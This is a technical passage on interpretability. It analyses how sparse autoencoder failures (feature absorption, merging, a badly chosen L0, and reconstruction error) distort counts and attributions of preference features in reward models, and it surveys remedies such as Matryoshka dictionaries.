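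Comparing feature counts at a fixed dictionary width is safer than relying on absolute counts. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* argues this for its own counts, which change with the dictionary's settings but remain comparable between networks when those settings are the same. If a researcher trained identically configured dictionaries on a model before and after preference training, and found two preference latents in the first and five in the second, that would be some evidence that training had changed how the model represents preference. But the model might have one preference feature both times, split across more styles of good answer after training.

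## The sparsity setting: absorbed and merged latents

Two dictionaries of the same width can yield different numbers of preference latents if their L0 differs. The difference usually comes from one of two faults. In *feature absorption*, a general latent fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead, which can make one preference feature look patchy. In *feature merging*, one latent mixes several features that tend to occur together, which can make them look like a single feature. Shi and colleagues list both, along with feature splitting, among the documented failures of sparse dictionaries.

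### How a general latent gets a gap

Suppose a model represents good answers along a direction $p$ and safe refusals along a direction $c$, both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose also that every safe refusal in the data is a good answer. The dictionary's input is then $p$ for an ordinary good answer and $p + c$ for a safe refusal.

A dictionary with one latent along $p$ and one along $c$ reconstructs both inputs perfectly. On $p + c$, both latents have activation 1, so the L1 norm is 2.

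Another dictionary has latents along $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$. The second latent by itself can reconstruct a refusal with an activation of $\sqrt 2$, so L1 is 1.41. The first latent must be inactive on refusals, or the reconstruction would include $p$ twice. The encoder can do this by computing the first latent's activation from $p - c$, which gives 1 on an ordinary good answer and 0 on a refusal.

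Both dictionaries have zero error. If a fifth of good answers are refusals, the average L1 is 1.2 in the first and 1.08 in the second, so any sparsity penalty favours the second. Unlike in the splits described earlier, the general latent remains, and on the four fifths of good answers that aren't refusals, it looks like a working latent for quality.

As before, the value head reads only $p$, so every good answer scores 1. Setting the quality latent to zero lowers the score of ordinary good answers by 1 and leaves refusals unchanged, for an average drop of 0.8. This ablation understates the role of $p$, which accounts for the whole score on every good answer. The refusal latent contributes a full point on refusals, even though the head gives no weight to $c$. A researcher who looked for preference latents using only safety pairs, where the preferred answer is nearly always a refusal, would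 pick the refusal latent and might conclude that the model rewards refusing.

Each additional specific latent can create another gap in the quality latent's activations. If the dictionary also has latents for good code and good poems, the quality latent may not activate on those either. Once specific latents cover every good answer, the general latent is redundant and the feature has split completely.

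### Absorption on the first-letter task

Absorption is hard to measure for quality, because nobody has an independent record of when the model represents an answer as good. Chanin and colleagues chose a property with known answers, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that ask for a word's first letter, and trained a logistic regression, or *probe*, to predict the letter from the activation at the word's token. For each letter, they found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's, in the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

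None of these dictionaries matched the probe. At low L0, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words. At high L0, they were active on most of the right words but also on many wrong ones.

One dictionary at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, had a latent for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.81. This latent did not activate on the word "short", while a latent for variants of "short" did. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

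The researchers then ablated latents one at a time on this word, setting each to zero and measuring how much less the model favoured the letter S. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model still used the general feature on "short" while the general latent was inactive.

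To measure how often this happens, they used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Find all the latents that share the letter, by adding latents to a probe for as long as each new one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words on which all of these latents are silent, although the logistic regression gets the letter right.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on those words. The effect is the drop in the correct letter's logit (the model's raw score for it) relative to the average logit of the wrong letters.
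4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next.

The *absorption rate* is this count divided by the number of words that the logistic regression classifies correctly. It was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with lower L0. The researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including L1 and TopK dictionaries for two other small models.

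The absorption rate can be large. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports 0.49 on the first-letter task for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others.

These rates are probably underestimates, because the metric only counts cases where the general latents don't activate at all and a single other latent clearly dominates. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has moved the letter's information to another token. This matters for preference work because a value head reads the top layer. Chanin and colleagues suggest a version without ablation that measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. In a reward model, the head's weights $w$ could replace the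 probe.

They also tried to change the model's answer by setting the true letter's latent to zero and another letter's latent to its usual level. This worked better in the narrower dictionaries, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. These results are averages, though, and the edit changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Ablating a quality latent could give the same mixture, in which case a modest average effect would be a poor measure of how much the model depends on the feature.

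### The proof and its assumptions

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss. In the notation used above, they consider a family of dictionaries with a parameter $\delta$ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption):

- The first latent has encoder $p - \delta c$ and decoder $p$.
- The second latent has encoder $c$ and decoder $c + \delta p$.

On the input $p$, the activations are 1 and 0. On $p + c$ they are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)p + c + \delta p = p + c$. The error is therefore zero for every $\delta$. If $P_1$ is the probability of $p$ alone and $P_{12}$ the probability of $p + c$, the expected L1 is

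$$P_1 + (2-\delta)\,P_{12},$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ grows. Within this family, training pushes towards full absorption whenever the two features occur together at all.

The L1 on $p + c$ falls to 1 here instead of 1.41 because the second decoder direction lengthens as $\delta$ grows, reaching $\sqrt 2$. Many dictionaries keep their decoder directions at length 1. With that constraint, the L1 on $p + c$ is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still keeps falling as $\delta$ grows, from 2 to 1.41, so the conclusion holds for them too.

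The proof compares dictionaries within one family, so it doesn't show that full absorption is the best solution overall, or how common it is. It also concerns L1 sparsity. L0 doesn't improve until absorption is complete, because both latents are active on $p + c$ for any $\delta$ below 1. TopK dictionaries can still gain from absorption, because it frees an active latent for some other feature. A BatchTopK dictionary trained on synthetic data with 12 features showed clear absorption.

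The assumption that matters most for preference is that $c$ never occurs without $p$. It holds for spelling, because every "short" starts with S, but annotators reject some safe refusals, for example when the request was harmless. The researchers tried a looser case on synthetic data, in which the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent still activated when both features were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. They got a stronger effect by keeping the strict hierarchy and letting the general feature's strength vary. When the specific feature was also present, the general latent's activation was 0.22 with the general feature at full strength and zero with it at 0.75. They call this *partial absorption*. If a quality latent behaved this way, it would be weakly active on good refusals, and a researcher could easily wrongly conclude that the model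 rates refusals as mediocre.

### Merging in narrow dictionaries

Wider dictionaries absorb more, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that narrower ones have the opposite fault, which they call *hedging*. When a dictionary has no latent available for a feature, training can reduce the dictionary's error by mixing some of that feature into its existing latents.

Suppose the dictionary in the refusal example has only one latent, tilted by an angle $\theta$ from $p$ towards $c$. The squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ on an ordinary good answer and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ on a refusal. If a fifth of good answers are refusals, the average is

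$$0.8\,\sin^2\theta + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta),$$

which is lowest at about 13°. The latent then contains about 0.24 times as much of $c$ as of $p$. This agrees well with the experiments in *Feature Hedging*, where a one-latent dictionary trained on synthetic data with the same proportions had a ratio of about a quarter. Raising the sparsity penalty didn't help, since the tilted latent is active on exactly the same inputs as the correct one.

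A latent can merge two features even when they don't form a hierarchy. When the second feature occurred in 20% of the inputs that had the first and 10% of those that didn't, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty (0.001) but not under a stronger one (0.1). When the two features tended to avoid each other, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference. In both cases, a dictionary with two latents recovered both features.

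| | Absorption | Merging in a narrow dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Squared reconstruction error |
| Relation between features | One implies the other, at least nearly | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Latents available | Enough for both features | Too few |
| Encoder and decoder | Differ from each other | Change in the same way |
| In a wider dictionary | Gets worse | Gets better |

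The fourth row suggests an easy way to check a preference latent for absorption. If the encoder direction has a negative component for some kind of good answer and the decoder direction doesn't, absorption is a likely cause. Chanin and colleagues caution that the two directions may differ for other reasons.

To measure merging in real models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training both the extended and the original versions. If an old latent had been mixing in a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that component. So they measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, and subtracted the amount expected from random directions. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to track stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new direction tracked "rel", an attribute that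 web pages use mainly to link stylesheets.

They tried widths from 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Merging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, but some occurred at every width. L0 mattered much less in this test, although very low values made merging somewhat worse in BatchTopK dictionaries. The anchor latents that Sinha and colleagues followed through preference training come from a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Those latents may well be mixtures, though the amount of merging at a given width could differ between models.

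### An L0 that is too low or too high

A dictionary can also merge features when it has enough latents but too few of them can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) study this in *Sparse but Wrong* using synthetic data, for which they know the *true L0*, the average number of features present in an input.

They prove the simplest case, with two features, two latents and only one latent active at a time. Suppose 30% of inputs are correct but not polite and 10% are both, while some others are only polite. If the first latent points exactly at correctness and the second at politeness, the dictionary misses one feature on every input that has both, for an average error of 0.1. Tilting the first latent towards politeness by $\theta$ changes this to

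$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

A small tilt adds to the loss in proportion to $\theta^2$ and reduces it in proportion to $\theta$, so some tilt always lowers the loss overall. The best tilt is about 17°, with an error of 0.07. Training therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

The proof assumes a dictionary with no biases and the same weights for encoder and decoder, and requires only that the two features sometimes occur together. In the paper's toy experiments, an L0 slightly below the true value caused no mixing between uncorrelated features. The proof is therefore probably a poor guide to how much weakly correlated features mix.

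In a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, a dictionary with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. A dictionary whose L0 started too high and was lowered to 11 during training also recovered the features, while one whose L0 started too low and was raised to 11 ended with many wrong latents.

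Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had 4.88. A researcher who chose the dictionary with the lower error would discard the correct one. A low FVU is therefore weak evidence for a preference latent found in a very sparse dictionary.

In a real model, the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, since latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probes that each used a few latents worked best near 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100. The researchers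 warn that the measure sometimes has a broad minimum, so it is more useful for ruling out an L0 that is far too low than for finding the best one.

In the first-letter experiments, the best single latents came from dictionaries with a lower L0, about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. This doesn't necessarily conflict with *Sparse but Wrong*, because at least some of that paper's probes combine 16 latents, while the first-letter scores use one. A claim about a single preference latent is closer to the one-latent test. The best L0 in that test also varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly suspect that an L0 of 750 in a Gemma dictionary was too high for some latents and too low for others. If so, the best L0 for a common feature such as politeness may not suit a rare one such as safe refusal.

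The best L0 also depends on width. With 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features, the best L0 fell from 11 to 7.6, and the latents still contained some of the features that had no latent of their own. Comparing preference latents across widths at a fixed L0 therefore mixes the effect of width with the effect of a poorly chosen L0, because the same L0 may be about right for one width and too low for a wider one.

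### Length, politeness and correctness in one latent

Merging is a more serious problem than absorption for a claim that a model has a single preference feature. The experiments above used synthetic data and general text, not preference pairs, so what follows about preference is an inference.

Suppose half of the relevant answers are long, polite and correct, and the other half have just one of these traits, with each trait equally common. The traits' directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the decoder's bias is zero. The merged direction is the sum of the three directions, divided by $\sqrt 3$ to give it length 1.

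| Latents for these traits | Most that can be active | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 1.33 |
| Merged | 1 | 0.33 |
| Correctness, politeness, length | 1 | 1.00 |
| Merged, correctness, politeness | 1 | 0.11 |
| Correctness, politeness, length | 3 | 0 |

When the dictionary has only one latent, the merged direction has a quarter of the error of a pure correctness latent. When it has three latents but only one can be active at a time, a dictionary that includes a merged latent is still better than one with a separate latent for each trait. Three separate latents are a good solution only when the dictionary has enough latents and allows enough of them to be active at once.

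Now suppose the value head rewards only correctness, giving one point to each correct answer. On an answer with all three traits, the merged latent has an activation of 1.73 and contributes one point. If most preferred answers have all three traits and most rejected answers have none, this latent accounts for almost the whole reward margin. It is most active on answers with all three traits, so a researcher would probably label it "quality".

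The latent would contribute the same full point on those answers if the head gave a third of a point to each trait. Its contribution there therefore can't show whether the reward model rewards only correctness or also length and manners. The two models' scores differ only on answers with some but not all of the traits. On a polite but wrong answer, for example, the merged latent contributes 0.33 points in both cases, but the true score is 0 if the head rewards only correctness and 0.33 if it rewards all three traits.

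Intervening on the merged latent would also seem to confirm the label, because raising it adds correctness, politeness and length together, and the score goes up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixtures like this help explain why steering language models with single latents often disappoints, since a mixed latent can add combinations of features that never occur in real text.

How much this happens depends on how strongly the traits are correlated in the dictionary's training data, which don't have to be preference pairs. Length and correctness may have little correlation in general web text, but they could be strongly correlated in a dataset containing only answers written to please annotators.

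### Remedies and their costs

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the *Matryoshka* sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders the latents and trains several nested dictionaries at once. The loss adds up the squared errors of reconstructions that use only the first $m$ latents, for several values of $m$:

$$\sum_{m} \big\|h - \hat h_m\big\|^2.$$

In the refusal example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the latent for $p$. Its squared error on refusals is then 2 if this latent is inactive and 1 if it is active at 1. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by only $0.59\lambda$, so for ordinary values of $\lambda$ the loss is lower when the latent stays active.

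*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had a latent that activated on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had both a general latent for female words and one for Lily.

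Matryoshka dictionaries with 65,536 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task at an L0 of 40, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. They needed an average of one latent per letter, while BatchTopK needed three. Matryoshka dictionaries were also better for removing one concept while leaving others intact, but they explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer. This trade-off looks good for preference work unless the lost variance lies along the value head's direction.

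Merging is the more serious problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso point out that the innermost dictionaries are narrow, so they mix features as other narrow dictionaries do. They propose giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, so that the two faults partly cancel. In one synthetic case, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries that gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one did better on several tests than either standard or Matryoshka dictionaries. However, higher weights worked better on a test of removing spurious concepts, which they couldn't explain.

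A single weight can't perfectly suit specific features that occur at different rates. When three specific features occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the cases where the general one was present, the best weight left a little of the most common feature mixed into the general latent and a slight gap for the rarest. A quality latent trained this way might lean towards the most common kind of good answer and be slightly too weak on the rarest.

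Other remedies concern L0. In the synthetic experiments in *Sparse but Wrong*, JumpReLU dictionaries reached an L0 close to the true value under a wide range of penalties. On Gemma 2 2B, they also got worse more slowly than BatchTopK dictionaries when L0 was too high. *Interpretability as Compression* instead chooses settings by how compactly a dictionary describes the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this method can't select an L0 for a given width because it requires dictionaries with nearly equal reconstruction error.

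None of this guarantees that another training run would find the same preference latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes this criticism of Matryoshka training, which favours general latents in the inner dictionaries but doesn't ensure that the same ones appear across runs or sparsity levels. A broad quality latent in the innermost dictionary is also the kind of latent the training objective encourages, and it may well be a mixture because so few latents are available there.

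## Reconstruction error: the part of the reward the dictionary leaves out

Absorption and merging affect which latents carry a preference feature. Part of the feature can also be missing from every latent, because a dictionary rarely reconstructs an activation perfectly. The value head reads the whole activation, including the reconstruction error, so some of the reward may come from that error.

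### Dividing a reward between the latents and the residual

At the layer the value head reads, the reward is exactly the sum of a constant (from the value head and the decoder's bias), a term $z_i\,(w^\top d_i)$ for each latent, and a term $w^\top e$ for the reconstruction error.

For a preference pair, write $\Delta$ for the preferred answer's value minus the rejected answer's. The constant cancels, and the reward margin is

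$$\Delta r = \sum_i \Delta z_i\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top \Delta e.$$

Anything the dictionary leaves out of both answers equally, such as part of their shared topic, also cancels, so a large residual can have little effect on the margin. The latents and the residual can also contribute with opposite signs. If the latents contribute 2.5 points to a margin of 2 and the residual contributes −0.5, the latents account for 125% of the margin, so it is clearer to report the residual's contribution in points than as a percentage.

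*reward-lens* divides the reward in the same way but drops the residual's share and writes "≈" instead of "=". This approximation is fine for ranking latents by $w^\top d_i$, but it can't establish how many preference features there are, because the dropped term could contain another one.

Zhang and colleagues change the model so that the residual doesn't contribute to the score. They discard everything above the language model's middle layer and use a value head that reads only the latents. They then train the lower layers and the head on preference data while keeping the encoder fixed. Preference information in the residual can't affect the score unless training moves it into the latents. The whole score therefore comes from the latents, but this is true of the new model and doesn't show how much of an ordinary reward model's score comes from its residual.

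### Why a low FVU is not enough

Suppose answers vary mostly in topic, with a variance of 99, and slightly in quality, with a variance of 1, along two directions at right angles. A dictionary that reconstructs topic perfectly and omits quality has an FVU of 0.01. If the value head's output depends only on quality, all the variation in the reward comes from the residual.

In general, let $s$ be the share of the activation's variance that lies along $w$, and let $\text{FVU}_w$ be the FVU along that direction alone. The total is a weighted average:

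$$\text{FVU} = s\,\text{FVU}_w + (1-s)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

$\text{FVU}_w$ is equal to the average of $(w^\top e)^2$ divided by the variance of the reward, which makes it the relevant number for a preference claim. The equation only guarantees that

$$\text{FVU}_w \le \frac{\text{FVU}}{s}.$$

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the average direction carries $s = 1/4096$ of the variance. If $w$ were such a direction, an FVU of 0.1 would limit $\text{FVU}_w$ only to about 410. At a value of 1, the reconstruction already predicts the reward no better than guessing the average. If half of the variance lay along $w$, the same FVU would limit $\text{FVU}_w$ to 0.2. Preference training may well increase $s$, since it pushes the scores of good and bad answers apart. But anyone with the activations and the value head can measure $\text{FVU}_w$ directly, so there is little reason to rely on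 the bound.

Total FVU can greatly understate the error in a particular part of the activation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries on the middle layers of ten language models. In these layers, a few extremely large values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. The dictionaries reconstructed this direction almost perfectly, so their total FVU was low. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in all other directions. If $s_1$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, the FVU elsewhere should be about $1/(1-s_1)$ times the total FVU. This formula was accurate to within 0.2% on the models Delisle and Tan measured.

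The problem may be smaller where a value head reads the activation. Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction held much less of the variance at the final layer of Pythia-1.4B. A value head also normally reads the last token, and excluding the first token of each text reduced the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the share was still 99.7% without the first token.

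Variance is also a poor guide to what affects a model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into two parts, the smaller of which had a median of 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers replaced the smaller part with the smaller part of another concept's vector, that other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the larger part. The experiment used proprietary models and Shi and colleagues found no replication, so it is better used as an illustration than as an estimate of how common such cases are.

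### Normalisation and earlier layers

Many models normalise the last activation before the value head reads it. Llama models, for example, divide it by its root mean square $\rho(h)$ and multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. One can fold the gains into the head's weights, giving $\tilde w$, but the divisor is different for every answer. For a dictionary trained on activations before normalisation, the division becomes

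$$r = b + \frac{1}{\rho(h)}\Big(\tilde w^\top b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,(\tilde w^\top d_i) + \tilde w^\top e\Big).$$

The sum is still exact, but the decoder's bias no longer contributes the same amount to both answers in a pair, so it doesn't cancel in the margin. A latent's share also no longer equals the drop in score from removing that latent. Suppose one latent contributes $(3, 0)$ to the activation and another $(0, 4)$, the normalisation divides by the vector's length, and the head reads the first coordinate. The score is $3/5 = 0.6$, and the second latent's share is zero. Removing the second latent raises the score to $3/3 = 1$, because the divisor falls from 5 to 3.

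The residual's share can mislead in the same way. If the reconstruction were the activation scaled by 0.9, the formula would assign a tenth of the score (apart from $b$) to the residual. But normalisation would undo the scaling, so replacing the activation with the reconstruction wouldn't change the score. Training the dictionary on normalised activations avoids both problems.

*reward-lens* treats the normalisation as absorbed into $w$, but keeps it in the model when computing scores. Treating it as absorbed is a reasonable approximation when $\rho(h)$ is similar for both answers.

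At earlier layers there is no exact division, because the later layers transform the latents and the residual together. Attention can also move information from the residual at one token to the final token. There are two common ways to estimate how much the residual matters:

- **Ablation** replaces $h$ with $\hat h$ at every token, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much the score changes.
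- **Attribution** multiplies the residual by the gradient of the score with respect to $h$. It needs less computation but assumes that the score changes linearly as the residual is removed.

Multiplying an early latent's direction by $w$ is not a substitute for either. *reward-lens* tracks how the difference between preferred and rejected answers along $w$ develops through the layers of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. On average, this difference first reached half its final value about 90% of the way through the model. Before that, much of what later affects the score may lie along other directions.

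The same paper compares how much each attention and feedforward sublayer writes along $w$ with the effect of replacing that sublayer's output. Over about 695 preference pairs per model, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for a second reward model. Part of the disagreement is expected, since an early sublayer can affect the score through later ones without writing anything along $w$. The experiment didn't test sparse autoencoder latents, but it suggests that a direct contribution at an early layer is weak evidence of a causal one.

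Ablation can also make a latent look important to a score even if the property it seems to represent has little to do with that score. Delisle and Tan found that their dictionaries often represented the dominant direction with several latents whose other components cancelled out. Ablating one of these latents broke the cancellation, which accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage in the models they tested.

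### Predicting the residual from the activation

Researchers often call the reconstruction error *dark matter*. If it were random noise, it would matter little for counting features. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear regressions to measure how much of the error is predictable from the original activation. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from general text. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of these activations and tested them on the rest.

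The first regression predicted the residual's squared length, $\|e\|^2$. Across widths, sparsity settings, layers and models, it explained 70–95% of the variance. Simpler predictors, such as token identity or activation length, did much worse except in the first few layers.

We would expect this if the residual contained many missing features. Suppose a vector is a sum of orthogonal features with directions $v_j$ of length 1, each absent or present at a fixed strength $a_j$. Its squared length is the sum of $a_j^2$ over the features present. The dot product of the vector with $\sum_j a_j v_j$, taken over all features, gives the same sum, so a linear regression can predict the squared length perfectly.

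The second regression predicted the whole residual as $Bh$, where $B$ is a matrix fitted separately for each dictionary. It explained between 15% and 72% of the residual, and explained less for wider dictionaries and for those with higher L0. The predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so they did more than correct for reconstructions that were too short.

Engels and colleagues summarise these results by saying that about half of the residual and over 90% of its norm are linearly predictable. Shi and colleagues caution that the first figure averages the explained variance over coordinates. This gives coordinates with very little variance as much weight as those with a lot, so the regression may not explain half of the residual's total variance.

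Based on the two regressions, we can split the residual into a linear part, $Bh$, and a nonlinear part, $e - Bh$. Suppose the activation is $a\,p + c\,q$, where $p$ and $q$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and the dictionary has a latent only for $p$. The residual is $c\,q$, which is a linear function of the activation, so this kind of missing feature falls entirely in the linear part. Now suppose the dictionary has latents for both, but the latent for $p$ is inactive whenever $a$ is below 0.5. The residual is $a\,p$ below the threshold and zero above it, which no linear function can match exactly. If $p$ represents quality, the dictionary loses the difference between two mediocre answers, and the whole margin between them could come from the residual.

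The linear part of the residual contributes $w^\top B h = (B^\top w)^\top h$ to the reward, which is the dot product of the activation with one fixed direction, $B^\top w$. A researcher could fit this direction for a reward model to see how much of the residual's contribution is linearly predictable. The direction might still combine many features, as $w$ itself does.

### Errors that remain as dictionaries get wider

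Engels and colleagues explain the residual as a sum of three things:

- features that the dictionary hasn't learned;
- dense structure in the activation, which doesn't reduce to a few active directions;
- errors that the dictionary introduces when it estimates the features it has learned.

They suggest that the linear part consists mostly of the first two and the nonlinear part mostly of the third. To check this, they treated a dictionary's reconstructions as real activations and added known amounts of noise before or after encoding. Their estimates of the dense and introduced error correlated with the amounts of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. A similar test with random directions instead of learned ones didn't work, so the interpretation depends on how closely the synthetic data resemble real activations.

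In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries got wider at a fixed L0, while the linear part shrank. In some other layers, the nonlinear part also shrank somewhat, though there were too few dictionaries to be sure. This fits the idea that a wider dictionary learns missing features but still makes estimation errors.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted curve that Shi and colleagues quote for a dictionary with $M$ latents is

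$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317}.$$

This gives about 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for 1,048,576. Making the dictionary 64 times as wide removes less than a third of the unexplained variance. The curve levels off at 0.186, but that value is extrapolated beyond the widths Engels and colleagues measured, and it doesn't rule out a lower error with a better method.

Wider dictionaries also tend to fail on the same tokens as narrow ones. Engels and colleagues predicted a wider dictionary's squared error on each token by multiplying a narrow dictionary's error by a single constant. The predictions were good but worsened as the difference in width grew. If a narrow dictionary reconstructs a certain kind of good answer poorly, a wider one probably will too. Finding one preference latent at several widths is therefore weaker evidence for a single preference feature than it seems,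 because all the dictionaries may be missing the same thing.

The linear and nonlinear parts also differ slightly in other ways. Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each part of one dictionary's residual. The new dictionaries left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part. A language model's descriptions of the new latents were about five percentage points more accurate for the linear part. Both differences are in the expected direction, but 54% is high for something that supposedly consists largely of features a dictionary could learn.

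The nonlinear part also affects the model's output. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the language model's next-word predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. So researchers studying rewards can't dismiss the nonlinear part as harmless noise, although this experiment didn't measure rewards.

They tried two ways of reducing the nonlinear part. The first kept the decoder but replaced the encoder with *gradient pursuit*, a slower procedure that searches for a good set of active latents for each activation while keeping L0 the same. This reduced total FVU by 3% to 5% but had almost no effect on the nonlinear part, so choosing better activations for the existing latents doesn't seem to be enough, at least with this search method.

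The second predicted the error from the outputs of dictionaries trained on the preceding layer and on the attention and feedforward sublayers. Those outputs explained 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part and 6% to 10% of the total residual. The dictionary's own output explained 50% of the nonlinear part, which is partly expected because the nonlinear part is calculated from that output. The results suggest that, in a reward model, an earlier dictionary could contain some of the preference information that a later one fails to reconstruct, but probably not most of it.

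### Dictionaries for a single domain

If unlearned features make up much of the residual, training a dictionary on a narrower kind of text should help, since more of its latents can represent features common in that text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tried this with clinical text. They trained JumpReLU dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 195,000 medical questions with their answers and any available explanations. They compared these with the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Lieberum and colleagues had trained on general text.

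The clinical dictionaries explained 15% to 20% more variance across the range of L0. The language model also made better predictions when it used their reconstructions. The dictionaries achieved this with about 49 million training tokens, roughly 1% or less of the number Lieberum and colleagues used.

O'Neill and colleagues repeated the dark matter study's regressions on Gemma 2 9B. The clinical dictionaries left a smaller residual, and both the residual and its norm were harder to predict linearly from the activation. This is consistent with the clinical dictionaries having learned features that the general ones missed. Their latents included one for infectious mononucleosis and one for the hair cells of the inner ear, while the general dictionary's examples included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". These examples are selected, though, and the general dictionary also had a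 latent for medical imaging.

Some of the improvement probably comes from training and testing on the same kind of text. The clinical data also came largely from multiple-choice exams, whose regular format may be easy to reconstruct. The study therefore shows that a specialised dictionary can be better on its own domain, but it doesn't show how well the latents would work on text such as doctors' notes.

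Preference data could be a similar domain. A property such as refusing politely may be rare in general text but common among answers a reward model scores. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 case study by Kissane and colleagues in which dictionaries trained on general text lacked latents for refusal, while those trained on chat data had them. A researcher who searched only the general dictionaries for preference latents might have concluded that refusal played no part.

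A dictionary trained on preference pairs could therefore leave a smaller share of the reward in the residual, which would make a count of latents more complete. But it might also merge more of the traits that tend to go together in the paired answers, such as length and correctness, which could make the counted latents less accurate.

The amount of data is another problem, especially if the dictionary uses only the final token, which the value head reads. Zhang and colleagues trained their reward model on about 80,000 preference pairs, which contain around 160,000 final tokens. For a dictionary with 65,536 latents, that is only two or three final-token activations per latent. They trained their dictionary on 50 million sequences of general text instead. Training on general text first and then on chat and preference data might be a good compromise, but the clinical study didn't test this.

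### Different measures of dark matter

People use "dark matter" for several different quantities, so the percentages in different papers may not be comparable. Shi and colleagues distinguish three. The first is the unexplained variance of the activations, as in the studies above. The second is the share of weighted paths from input to output that pass through reconstruction error nodes in an *attribution graph*. These graphs trace how latents affect each other and the model's output. The third is the share of prompts for which researchers couldn't find a satisfying explanation of the model's output.

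The residual's share of a reward is a fourth quantity:

| Quantity | What it is a share of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FVU | Activation variance | At most 35% for dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Paths through error nodes | Weighted paths from input to output | 39% in an 18-layer model |
| Unexplained outputs | Prompts that researchers tried | About three quarters for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
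| $\text{FVU}_w$ | Reward variance | 100% in the topic-and-quality example |

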